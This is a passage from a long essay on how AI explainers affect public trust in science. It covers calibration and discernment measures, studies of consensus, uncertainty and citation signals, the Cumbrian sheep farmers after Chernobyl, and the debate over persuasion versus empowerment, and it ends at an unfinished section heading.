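> A well-fitted N95 mask filters out most of the droplets that carry the virus, because these are larger than the virus itself and very small particles drift into the mask's fibres and stick. NIOSH, the US agency that approves these masks, requires them to stop at least 95% of the very small particles used in its test. You can check this on the agency's website. Researchers agree less about how much mask rules reduce infections across a population.

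This answer supports judging both the claim and the source. The explanation deals with the puzzle about the holes, and the agency's test gives the user a reason to think no other missing fact would reverse the conclusion. The user can also confirm the test without relying on the AI, though many won't.

### How much vigilance, and how much openness?

Gerken (2023), in *What type of deference to science do we owe each other?*, warns against asking laypeople to check too much. He writes that "epistemic vigilantes are as problematic as the gullible", because most people understand too little specialised science for their vigilance to help much. He recommends "appreciative deference", or accepting what a source says because one recognises that it is credible on the subject. For example, a patient who takes an antibiotic on a doctor's advice shouldn't stop because of a gut feeling or a sceptical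 neighbour. Appreciative deference takes little effort, so people without the time or education to investigate can also practise it.

This is a good argument against expecting people to investigate every source, but it is close to Osborne and Allchin's position, since they would teach people to recognise credible sources. The difficulty with AI is Gerken's own condition that the communication must reflect the science well enough. Someone who believes an AI explainer because science is credible has assumed that the answer reports the science correctly, and would defer just as much to a fluent answer from fringe physics. How much checking is sensible depends on the stakes. Hardly anyone needs to check an explanation of why the sky is blue, but it is worth taking a few minutes to check a health agency's website before stopping a medicine.

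Gerken also wants scientists and journalists to explain, where feasible, what kind of evidence supports a claim and how strong that evidence is. He expects this to help the public become about as confident as the scientists are, which would sometimes mean becoming less confident. He adds that researchers still need to test the idea directly.

Openness about how science works carries a different risk. Levy cites the philosopher Stephen John, who argued in 2018 that people with a mistaken idea of science can take routine, justified practices for fraud or corruption. Many laypeople think scientists should rarely or never defer to each other. Hardwig's physics paper might shock them, because its authors put their names to numbers they hadn't checked themselves. An AI explainer that describes such practices truthfully could lower trust that scientists deserve.

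Slater and colleagues' proposal is a possible reply, since people who understood why scientists rely on each other would have less reason to be shocked. But that understanding takes time to build, and an AI explainer may have only a few sentences. Keeping quiet about these practices seems worse, because dissenters will describe them without giving the reasons. An explainer can at least give the reason with the fact. It could explain that no single physicist could have made all the measurements, and report whether other teams have since got similar results.

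Some distrust is also justified. In the replication crisis, researchers repeated earlier studies and often did not get the published results. Levy thinks an important cause was that scientists put publishable results ahead of true ones. Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias, for example by exaggerating its evidence to attract funding. Outsiders find this bias very hard to detect because the other experts they might consult share it.

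An AI explainer that made people trust all scientists more would therefore not have given them informed trust. A better test, like the one for discernment, would measure whether the gap between people's trust in reliable and unreliable sources widens after they use the AI. Someone who believed every professor would get a perfect score unless the unreliable sources included some real scientists, such as those who published a company-funded trial that later independent trials contradicted.

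## Does showing how well supported a claim is help people?

An AI explainer could attach a signal to each answer showing how well supported it is, such as how many experts agree, how good the studies are, how sure the system is, or a link to a source. Laypeople who can't assess the science could use these signals to decide how much to believe it. But the signals might also make people trust everything more, or suspect everything more. Researchers need two measures, discernment and calibration, to tell these outcomes apart.

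### Two ways to keep score

Discernment, the gap between people's average belief in well-supported and poorly supported claims, can be used to evaluate warnings as well as lessons. If a warning lowers average belief in well-supported claims from 80 to 70 out of 100, and in poorly supported claims from 50 to 40, discernment stays at 30. If it lowered belief only in the poorly supported claims, discernment would rise to 40.

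Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If an AI system attaches "90% sure" to a set of answers and 70% of them are right, it is miscalibrated by 20 points. To score a whole system, researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group, and give larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

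Suppose the system is 90% sure of each of 60 answers and gets 42 (70%) right, and is 60% sure of each of another 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 points in the first group and zero in the second, so its calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 points. Researchers can use the same calculation to score a user who reads the answers and estimates how likely each one is to be right.

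A confidence signal can be well calibrated without being useful. This system got 66 of its 100 answers right, so labeling every answer "66% sure" would have cut its calibration error to zero without showing users which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination by comparing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right answer came with more confidence. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect judge would score 100%.

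### When scientists agree

Researchers have tested consensus messages most often on climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) asked 10,527 people what share of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The average guess was about 85%, and 72% of participants guessed below 97%, which the researchers take as the true figure. One group then read the 97% figure, while a control group didn't.

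Reading the figure raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, which puts a typical reader above about 68% of the control group. It had much less effect on people's own beliefs. Belief that climate change is real rose by 0.06 standard deviations and belief that humans cause it rose by 0.10, which would put a typical reader above only 52% and 54% of the control group. Worry rose by a similarly small amount, and support for public action probably didn't change. A pooled analysis of 43 earlier experiments, which also covered genetically modified food and vaccination, found a similar pattern, with effects of 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief.

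People had just read the number the researchers asked them for, so the larger effect shows only that they accepted the number or at least remembered it. That still counts as knowledge transfer. The effect on belief is a better test of whether the signal helps people judge the claim. It may be an underestimate, since two-thirds of the participants had university degrees and many probably accepted climate change already. Even a small effect is worthwhile, because a consensus message is only one sentence long.

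Slater and colleagues proposed that people might respond more if they understood why agreement among scientists counts as evidence. Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change* describes an experiment in which researchers led by Aart van Stekelenburg explained what scientific consensus means before telling people what most scientists think. This corrected misconceptions about the safety of genetically modified food but was less effective for climate change. The difference fits the American surveys, in which people's views differed by party on climate change but not on genetically modified food.

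Some critics worried that consensus messages would push conservatives further away. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. They found that conservatives may resent the messages, but found no evidence that the messages backfire. In the 27-country test, people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, because they started further from the truth. Većkalov and colleagues add that if two people both started with an estimate of 75%, the more left-wing one would probably correct it more. Trust still matters, as Levy would expect, but people with little trust also corrected their estimates.

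All these experiments used claims that experts overwhelmingly accept, so more belief was always the right result. They can't show whether people would respond sensibly to partial agreement, which an AI explainer often has to report. Većkalov and colleagues cite earlier findings that even a little dissent among scientists can weaken a consensus message. In their own study, also telling a third group that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis did no more to change beliefs than the 97% figure alone. They suggest that 88% may not have sounded high enough, though people had already estimated that figure fairly accurately. If anything short of near-unanimity sounds like a dispute, an honest report that four in five experts agree could leave people less sure than they should be.

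### Margins of error and grades of evidence

Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, people who saw a number with its uncertainty were less confident in the number, as they should have been, but didn't lose trust in its source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) write in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* that a growing body of research suggests the same.

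This result supports being open about uncertainty, but it applies most clearly to uncertainty given as numbers, such as "60%, with a likely range of 50% to 70%". AI explainers more often use words such as "may" and "possibly", and readers can't tell from "may" whether the chance is 20% or 80%.

A margin of error also doesn't reflect the quality of the research. A large study can produce a precise figure and still be badly designed, for example if the people who took the treatment were healthier to begin with. Some health bodies therefore grade the evidence as high, moderate or low quality.

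Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested such grades during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*. In two trials, they showed 2,140 Americans an infographic about how well eye protection reduces transmission of the virus. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. In one trial, they were also less willing to wear it. People told that the evidence was high quality responded much like people told nothing about its quality.

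So without a label, people assumed that the evidence was good. If the same is true of AI answers, an explainer that doesn't mention the quality of the evidence leaves users thinking it's strong. An explainer would then need to mention quality mainly when the evidence is weak, which would also keep most answers short.

These trials come closer to testing discernment than the consensus experiments do. The infographic made the same claim each time, and people's belief in it depended on how good they thought the evidence was. Accurate labels of this kind on many claims should lead people to believe the weak ones less and keep believing the strong ones. But Schneider and colleagues tested only one claim, and people might stop noticing the label after seeing it on 50 answers.

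Schneider and colleagues also point out an ethical dilemma. A precaution can be worth taking even when the evidence for it is poor, but people who learn how poor it is may not bother. If officials leave the label off for this reason, they rely on a false impression, and people who discover it will have good reason to trust the next announcement less. An explainer can instead keep the evidence separate from the decision, by telling people that the studies are weak but the precaution is cheap and harmless, and letting them decide.

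### Warnings that spill over

A grade describes the evidence for a particular claim, while many warnings cover a whole page or product. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, studied such warnings on search results about COVID-19 in three online experiments with 3,196 people in all. Seeing a false result didn't make people trust the accurate results less, but seeing a warning banner did. Lubag (2024), in *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*, describes a similar result for journalism, in which warnings and fact-checks lowered the credibility of accurate news.

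A little algebra shows why such warnings do so little for discernment. Suppose a warning lowers belief in a claim by d points wherever it appears. It appears on a share u of the unsound claims and a share s of the sound ones. Then:

change in discernment = d × (u − s)

A banner over the whole page applies the same warning to every claim, so discernment, the gap between belief in sound claims and belief in unsound ones, doesn't change however strong the warning is. Suppose instead that a warning lowers belief in a claim by 10 points and appears on 80% of unsound claims and 20% of sound ones. Average belief then falls from 50 to 42 for unsound claims and from 80 to 78 for sound ones, so discernment rises from 30 to 36. If the system flags sound claims more often than unsound ones, discernment falls.

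ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes works like the banner. The formula leaves out the effect a warning can have on claims that don't carry it. People might take the lack of a warning as approval, just as Schneider's participants took the lack of a grade as a sign of good evidence. A system that flags half of its doubtful answers could then make the other half more convincing.

### What users read into an AI answer

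AI models have some internal information about which of their answers are likely to be right. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Users normally see only the words of the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches users. Participants read an AI system's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

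The table shows the results for ordinary explanations. The last two columns give discrimination, on the scale where guessing scores 50%.

| AI model | Type of question | Share of answers that were right | Discrimination by the model | Discrimination by participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia | 63% | 78% | 59% |

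Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, although the models had much more information about which answers were right than their wording conveyed. Participants also generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers to multiple-choice questions.

The overconfidence partly results from how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many that the models had low confidence on, so the models got far more wrong than they would in everyday use. Someone who has found a chatbot reliable at home could reasonably expect more than 50% of its answers to be right. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because a user who expects every answer to be good could still be surer of some than others.

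In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants were more confident in long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in short ones (24 to 34 words). They were least confident in single sentences that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as they scored 54% for discrimination with the long explanations and 57% with the single sentences, which is no clear difference. Length is therefore a misleading signal of how well supported an answer is, and every AI explainer gives that signal even if its designers don't intend it.

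Participants trusted answers with "I am not sure" least, those with "I am somewhat sure" more, and those with "I am sure" most. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants made better calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers were no more accurate. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the AI's answers, and chose the same ones 82% of the time. When they overrode the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews other experiments with similar results. In one, displaying the AI's confidence didn't improve people's decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, hedged answers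 lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but didn't make people more accurate.

Honest hedging can still be useful, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful can ask a pharmacist or put off a decision, which these participants couldn't do. But a hedge is more useful if it comes with a suggestion of where to find out more, because a layperson rarely has a better answer ready.

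Signals of doubt can also lower trust more broadly than designers intend. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some participants saw orange highlighting on passages where the AI supposedly had low confidence, and others saw both orange and green, with green marking high confidence. Both versions lowered trust in the answers, and the orange-only version lowered it more. The effect was significant for the questions on vaccines and climate change.

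Li and Aral conclude that highlighting confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their design can't fully support this, because no group saw only the green, high-confidence highlighting. The two colours together lowered trust, but the green passages may have raised it by less than the orange, low-confidence ones lowered it. The researchers also measured trust in whole answers rather than in each passage, so the highlighting may have helped people tell which passages to trust without the experiment detecting it.

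People may also respond badly when they learn that a system's confidence is miscalibrated. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), researchers helped some participants recognise that an AI's confidence scores were too high or too low, and most of them then did. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell even when the scores were too low, from 4.99 to 4.42 on the researchers' scale. Such an AI is more accurate than its scores suggest, so a user who only corrected for the error would have trusted its predictions more. The participants seem to have treated poor calibration as a sign of a poor system.

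### Links that few people open

Citations are now the most common signal of support in AI answers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search engines with 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. Of the 2,848 answers, 91% had citations in the text, with about nine in each. Nearly 12% of health answers had none, the highest share of any topic. Users seem to like citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), people choosing between two AI answers tended to prefer the one with more citations.

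Users can open a citation to check a claim, or take its presence as a sign that the claim can be checked. That sign is useful only if bad answers are less likely to have citations. Li and Aral found that adding references to AI search answers raised trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. It wasn't significant for the questions on vaccine schedules and climate change, so the effect may be weaker for science than for the policy questions that made up most of the study.

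People rarely open the links in AI answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate, but ordinary use may be even lower, because most people reading an answer at home haven't been told to judge its accuracy.

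In a larger experiment, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants were free to check the answers, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. For every question, 82 of them visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 never visited any. Those who checked mostly searched for themselves, and links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened.

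In a study by Yazan and colleagues, participants checked correct answers about as often as wrong ones. Their general trust in chatbots was the best predictor of whether they checked. Those who trusted chatbots most were the least likely to check, although they most needed to. Participants checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Consulting another AI tool made them more accurate, but visiting ordinary web pages didn't. That result may not apply widely, because the researchers chose questions on which search results are misleading. The questions were also mostly general knowledge, such as which country has the most forest per person.

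More reminders to check answers may not solve the problem. In an experiment on election questions with 1,417 Germans, neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people more likely to say they would verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to say so. Verifying less is reasonable if the source supports the answer, but users who don't open the link have to trust that it does.

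AI search engines used to be poor at this. In a 2023 audit of four of them, quoted in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures are now largely outdated. Invented links have become rare, making up 1–2% of citations in the real conversations and laboratory tests covered by *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026).

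A link can lead to a real source that doesn't support the text. In the AI research reports that Singha Roy and colleagues checked, even the most careful system seemed to overstate about a quarter of its main conclusions. Overstatement is therefore probably a much bigger problem now than invented sources. It is also harder for users to notice, because they have to read the source with some care, whereas they can find a broken link by clicking it.

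Even an accurate citation can point to a bad source. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) warns that propagandists may flood the web with material to influence what AI systems retrieve. An answer could then make a false statement and link to a page that fully supports it. A measure of citation accuracy would count this as a success, so evaluators need to score source quality separately.

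### A chatty assistant and a button to check it

A conversational style can raise trust without providing any information about the evidence. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared set, and it replied with misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was, and participants trusted the more conversational version more.

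In Liao and Sundar's explanation, people tend to assume that a machine can't make subjective judgments or detect feelings, and this assumption makes them cautious. A chatty reply makes the assumption less likely to come to mind.

The researchers also tested four ways of helping people check the reply:

- no help
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people could click to see whether evidence backed the reply
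- the same button, but people had to click it to continue

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone wasn't enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked, a much higher rate than for ordinary citations. Clicking once for a verdict takes far less effort than opening a source and finding the relevant passage, although people in an experiment may also click a button because it's there.

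The assistant was always wrong, so lower trust was always the right response. The experiment shows that the button made people more sceptical, but it can't show whether the button helped them tell true replies from false ones. Testing that would require half of the replies to be true and the button to confirm the true ones. People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the required click is the better test. The button worked because the researchers knew the right answer. In a real product, the verdict would come from another automated check, which could also be wrong.

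Yazan and colleagues compared a neutral chatbot with a "warm" one that gave the same mix of right and wrong answers but added emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it. When it was right, warmth also seemed to increase agreement, but the difference just missed statistical significance. So warmth probably makes people more likely to agree in general, without changing how well they tell good answers from bad. A designer who wants users to respond to the evidence has a reason to keep the tone fairly plain, or at least to keep it the same whether the evidence is strong or weak.

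### What the system has to get right

Showing how well supported a claim is helps people only if the system can accurately assess the strength of the evidence and reports it faithfully. If a system can't distinguish weak evidence from strong, its u in the formula for warnings is no larger than its s, and careful wording won't make up for that.

In the models tested by Steyvers and colleagues, confidence was partly related to accuracy, but when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher confidence about a quarter of the time. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones answer far more questions correctly. But greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is a better guide to which answers are right. If a system is right 98% of the time and sounds equally sure of every answer, users can't tell from its tone which 2% are wrong. Such errors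 may be harder to catch, because people who rarely find a mistake have less reason to look for one.

A system's confidence in its answer also differs from the strength of the evidence. It can be nearly certain that the studies on eye protection are weak, in which case more reading won't help the user much because better studies haven't been done. Or it can be unsure whether it has remembered a well-established drug dose correctly, which the user can check in the package leaflet. A user who is told only that "this is uncertain" can't tell which situation they are in. Steyvers and colleagues tested only the model's confidence in its answers, and Schneider and colleagues tested only the quality of evidence, so neither study shows how well people distinguish the two.

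Recent models have some of the skills needed to grade evidence, as the GPT-5 models' results on single biomedical papers showed. But grading a claim also requires deciding which studies to include and how to handle conflicting results. For many medical questions, an official panel has already done this, and an explainer can report the panel's grade instead of making its own. Reporting the panel's grade is safer, and users can check it, but panels haven't covered every question and their reviews go out of date.

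Overstating confidence can do more harm than understating it. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) describes experiments in which people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. After the system gave some wrong answers with high confidence, people bet less on it and became worse at judging when it was right. Both effects lasted after its confidence became reliable again. Right answers given with low confidence did less harm. This is a reason to avoid "certainly" unless the evidence is overwhelming, but not to hedge every answer, because readers then can't use the hedges to tell which claims are less well supported.

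An answer about eye protection that follows these findings might read like this (the wording is invented):

> Eye protection may lower your risk of catching COVID-19 a little, but the evidence is weak. Most studies compared people who already wore it with people who didn't, so other precautions the wearers took could explain the difference. Better studies could change this answer. Eye protection is cheap and safe, so it may still be worth wearing if you're looking after someone who is ill. Your national health agency's guidance will show how it rates the evidence.

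The answer gives the grade in its first sentence, so that someone who reads no further still sees it. It also gives the reason for the grade and makes clear that the doubt comes from the research rather than from the system's memory. It is short because a longer explanation might make people more confident in a poorly supported claim. Someone who asked whether antibiotics cure flu would get "no" and the reason, without a grade.

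## What can public engagement mean when a machine explains?

Suppose an AI explainer tells a nurse that the evidence for eye protection is weak, and she replies that infections fell on her ward after staff began wearing goggles. The AI will probably take this into account in its next message, and might ask what else changed on the ward. But nobody who studies eye protection will hear what she said, and no health agency will revise its guidance because of it.

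"Engagement" can mean dialogue or participation. In dialogue, the user can respond to an explanation and get a reply that addresses their point. In participation, what the public says can change the science or the policy. A chatbot offers dialogue by default but hardly any participation. A developer may use conversations to train a later model, but that doesn't change the research the model explains.

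Public participation in science is scarce even without machines. Pandey, Sbalchiero and colleagues (2025), in *Indifferent, Dogmatic or Pragmatic*, interviewed 205 scientists, nearly all biologists or physicists, in India, Italy, Britain and the United States. Following the sociologist Michel Callon, they distinguish between educating the public, debating with it, and producing knowledge with it, as when volunteers collect and analyse data. The scientists still mostly preferred education and one-way communication. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is rarely giving up a chance to influence research.

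Dialogue may also add little when the user is mistaken, since a single tailored message had most of the effect of a conversation in the experiments on conspiracy theories. Dialogue matters more when the expert is mistaken, as experts were in Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Britain. Government scientists said at first that the caesium would have no effects. Then lamb samples from the Cumbrian fells measured 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), when the limit was 1,000. On 20 June the agriculture ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area for three weeks. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that restrictions across the UK covered more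 than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock.

The three weeks rested on a reasonable calculation. A lamb excretes caesium fast enough to halve its level about every 12 days, so a lamb that starts at 1,500 will after t days have a level of:

1,500 × (1/2)^(t/12)

This falls below 1,000 after about 7 days and reaches about 450 after 21, but the formula holds only if the lamb takes in no more caesium. The scientists assumed the soil would lock the caesium away, because researchers had seen clay do this. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots took it up and the lambs ate it again with the grass. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

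Even then, the scientists expected levels to fall soon and advised farmers to wait. Wynne interviewed farmers in depth about this advice and the experiments that followed. The table compares some of the officials' and scientists' proposals with what the farmers knew.

| Proposal | What the farmers knew |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the lambs longer, on the cleaner valley grass | There is very little valley grass. It would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's lambs. |
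| Feed the sheep on imported fodder such as straw | One farmer had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw. |
| Fence sheep into plots to test bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium | Fell sheep roam over open land. They lose condition when fenced in, which would ruin the experiment. |

The scientists ignored the warning about the fences and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Some farmers who took the advice to wait lost their compensation because they hadn't sold their lambs within the set period.

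But the farmers could not have corrected the original forecast alone. They knew their soil was peat, but not how caesium behaves in peat. Someone had to combine the two facts. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had understood the problem at the time and had warned the government, which didn't listen to them either.

### Why trust broke down

The scientists had been wrong twice, with great confidence, and they didn't admit it. Farmers who watched them at work also saw how uncertain the measurements were. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, and the official measured them again and got the number down to three.

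The farmers also remembered the 1957 reactor fire at Sellafield, then called Windscale, the nuclear complex on the coast below the fells. The authorities had kept much about the accident secret. In 1986 the most contaminated farms lay in a crescent around the site, so many farmers suspected that the caesium had been there all along.

Scientists replied that they could identify the source. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while Sellafield's older material had about ten to one, because caesium-134 decays much faster. At public meetings they presented this as conclusive. It later emerged that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. Farmers had asked the ministry for pre-Chernobyl measurements from the fells, which nobody had taken, and it sent them figures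 for the coast.

The farmers who blamed Sellafield alone were wrong, but they had good reasons not to take the scientists' word for it. Wynne lists seven questions they were in effect asking. Several resemble the checks philosophers recommend to laypeople for judging a source, such as whether the experts' predictions come true, whether they accept criticism, and which institutions they belong to. Others apply only to people with knowledge of their own, such as whether the scientists took any notice of what local people knew, and whether the advice came in a form they could recognise. Predictions stated without any uncertainty were alien to the farmers, who coped with uncertainty every year.

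Wynne goes further and argues that trust depends on people's social identity. He thinks the farmers felt that the scientists were denying their standing as specialists. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* is sceptical of this reading, and most of the facts do fit a simpler one, that people stop believing experts who are repeatedly wrong and won't say so. But the simpler reading doesn't explain why farmers who doubted the official account in private refused to say so to journalists. Wynne attributes their silence to having neighbours and relatives who worked at Sellafield and needed to believe that it was safe. A survey would have missed this, although his interviews can't show how common it was.

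The restrictions lasted 26 years. Nisbet, who worked on alternatives to them in the 1990s, describes how relations improved as farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results. A local research institute won the farmers' trust by speaking plainly and admitting what it didn't know, but the distrust of central government never went away. Participants in a long dialogue in 1997 considered other ways of managing the problem, rejected many of them, and left the restrictions in place. The government lifted the restrictions in June 2012, after a workshop with farmers, a public consultation, and a new assessment that put the highest likely dose to consumers at about a fifth of the usual reference level. The farmers' views shaped how officials made and announced the decision, but the assessment probably did more to bring it about.

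### What would an AI explainer have told the farmers?

An AI explainer in June 1986 would probably have repeated the mistaken three-week forecast, because the published research and nearly all the government's experts supported it. An explainer built to transfer knowledge would have taught farmers how clay holds caesium. One built to show how well supported a claim is would have accurately reported strong agreement on the forecast.

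A more careful system might have noticed that the evidence came from a different kind of soil, which is the sort of detail that AI summaries tend to drop. Its answer to a farmer who mentioned peat could have looked like this (the wording is invented):

> The ministry expects levels to fall within three weeks. That forecast relies on studies of clay, which holds caesium tightly. I haven't found measurements for acid peat like yours, so levels could stay high for longer. Before you decide to keep your lambs, you could ask the ministry what its forecast assumes about the soil and tell it how long your valley grass would last.

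This would have helped the farmer a lot, since he might have sold earlier. The explainer might also have found those ecologists' warnings, if anyone had written them down. But the farmers' knowledge was unwritten. They learned it from their parents and neighbours, so it would have been missing from a model's training data, and the explainer could have found out about the grass or the fences only by asking them.

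A farmer who told an AI system that sheep waste away when fenced in would have got a sensible reply, but the bentonite trial would have gone ahead as planned. The system could help the farmer write to the ministry. With users' permission, its operator could also group similar objections and send them to the agency responsible, which would make them harder to ignore than a single complaint. Even this would be participation only if someone at the agency had a duty to reply and the power to change the trial.

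Such a channel would also carry mistakes. One farmer thought that the hot spots lay where steam from Sellafield's cooling towers hit the hillside. An explainer that deferred to local knowledge would have wrongly agreed with him, while one that deferred to the experts would have wrongly told him that Sellafield had nothing to do with the hot spots. Finding the right answer would have taken measurements on the fells.

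### Persuasion or empowerment?

In 2026, two articles in the *Journal of Science Communication* disputed what engagement is for. Anne Toomey and Kevin Elliott think that many advocates of dialogue still share an assumption with the deficit model. These advocates expect that if scientists listen well enough, everyone will end up agreeing with them. Toomey and Elliott want communicators to give up persuasion as their main goal, for three reasons. Attempts to persuade sceptics can backfire. Scientists sometimes turn out to be wrong, as they were when they rejected the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. And values shape science, so disagreeing with it isn't always a sign of ignorance.

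Values enter research when people decide whether to fund work on particle physics or heart disease, which harms to measure, and how much evidence to demand before calling a chemical dangerous. Toomey and Elliott argue that officials relied heavily on epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic, and so gave priority to how many lives a policy would save over how it would affect children out of school.

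They propose "scientific empowerment" as the goal instead, meaning that people have the ability and the opportunity to use science in their own lives and to influence science. Empowerment has a material side (access to education, information and treatment), a social and psychological side (feeling that science has something to do with you) and a civic side (being able to act, for instance by monitoring local air quality or taking part in planning).

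John Besley, Sara Yeo, Anthony Dudo and Shupei Yuan reply that this misdescribes persuasion, which they define as a field of research on how communication affects what people think, feel and do. It can be used to get people to accept scientists' conclusions, or to get them to consider scientists' advice in light of their own interests. Scientists in a recent survey rated the latter goal more highly than getting people to make particular decisions. Persuasion can also be used to get scientists to listen. They argue that a community group is more likely to speak up if its members believe that doing so is worthwhile, normal and feasible, and that persuasion research shows how to give them reasons to believe it.

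The reply is right that empowerment needs some theory of what moves people to act, and Besley and Yeo's earlier review supports the claim that the right information can change minds. But Toomey and Elliott mainly objected to the purpose of the method the reply defends, and research on persuasion can't settle who should choose that purpose.

Toomey and Elliott's case has weak points too. The evidence that persuasion backfires is patchy, and the pooled experiments on consensus messages found no sign of a backfire effect. They also argue that decades of persuasion haven't stemmed scepticism about vaccines and climate change, but that doesn't show how much scepticism there would have been without persuasion. They answer the worry that they would empower people who reject good evidence by saying that "genuine" empowerment would help people resist disinformation. Nobody has tested this, and any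 failure could be explained away by saying that the empowerment wasn't "genuine".

### Facts and values in genetically modified food

Genetically modified food is a useful test because Toomey and Elliott use it as an example. They say people may oppose it because they want a different kind of farming, not because they lack knowledge about its safety. The table separates questions about safety from questions about what kind of farming people want.

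| Question | What evidence can answer | What depends on values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the food now on sale safe to eat? | Nearly all of it | How small a remaining risk is acceptable |
| Should a regulator approve a new crop? | How likely the crop is to do harm, and what kind | Which mistake is worse, approving a harmful crop or blocking a harmless one |
| Should shops label the food? | What labels cost and how shoppers respond | How much a right to know is worth |
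| Should companies own patents on seeds? | What patents do to prices and research | Who ought to benefit from farming |

In the second row, facts and values are hard to pull apart, but a little algebra shows how they combine. Let p be the probability that a new crop is harmful, H the cost of approving a harmful crop, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Approval has the lower expected cost if:

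p × H < (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p < B / (B + H)

Someone who thinks that approving a harmful crop would be 10 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should approve it if the chance that it is harmful is below about 9%, while someone who thinks it would be 30 times as bad should approve it only below about 3%. If both accept an estimate of 5%, they will disagree about whether to approve the crop even though they agree on the facts. A scientist who calls the crop "safe" without giving them the estimate has chosen a threshold for them.

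This supports Toomey and Elliott on new crops, but much less on foods that people have eaten for decades. If the chance that such a food is harmful is one in a thousand, a person would have to think that accepting a harmful food is about a thousand times worse than rejecting a safe one to refuse it, so almost everyone's values would lead them to accept it. Some opponents also have the facts wrong, as surveys by Fernbach and colleagues showed.

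The approach of Besley and his co-authors works well for questions of fact. A person who fears that altered DNA is itself a poison has a false belief, and correcting it effectively is not disrespectful. On questions of value, however, an AI explainer that used the same techniques to make people care less about seed patents would be taking a political side in millions of conversations at once. It can instead give the estimate of the risk, explain what the decision depends on, and let the user weigh the considerations.

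### Do engagement exercises change anything?

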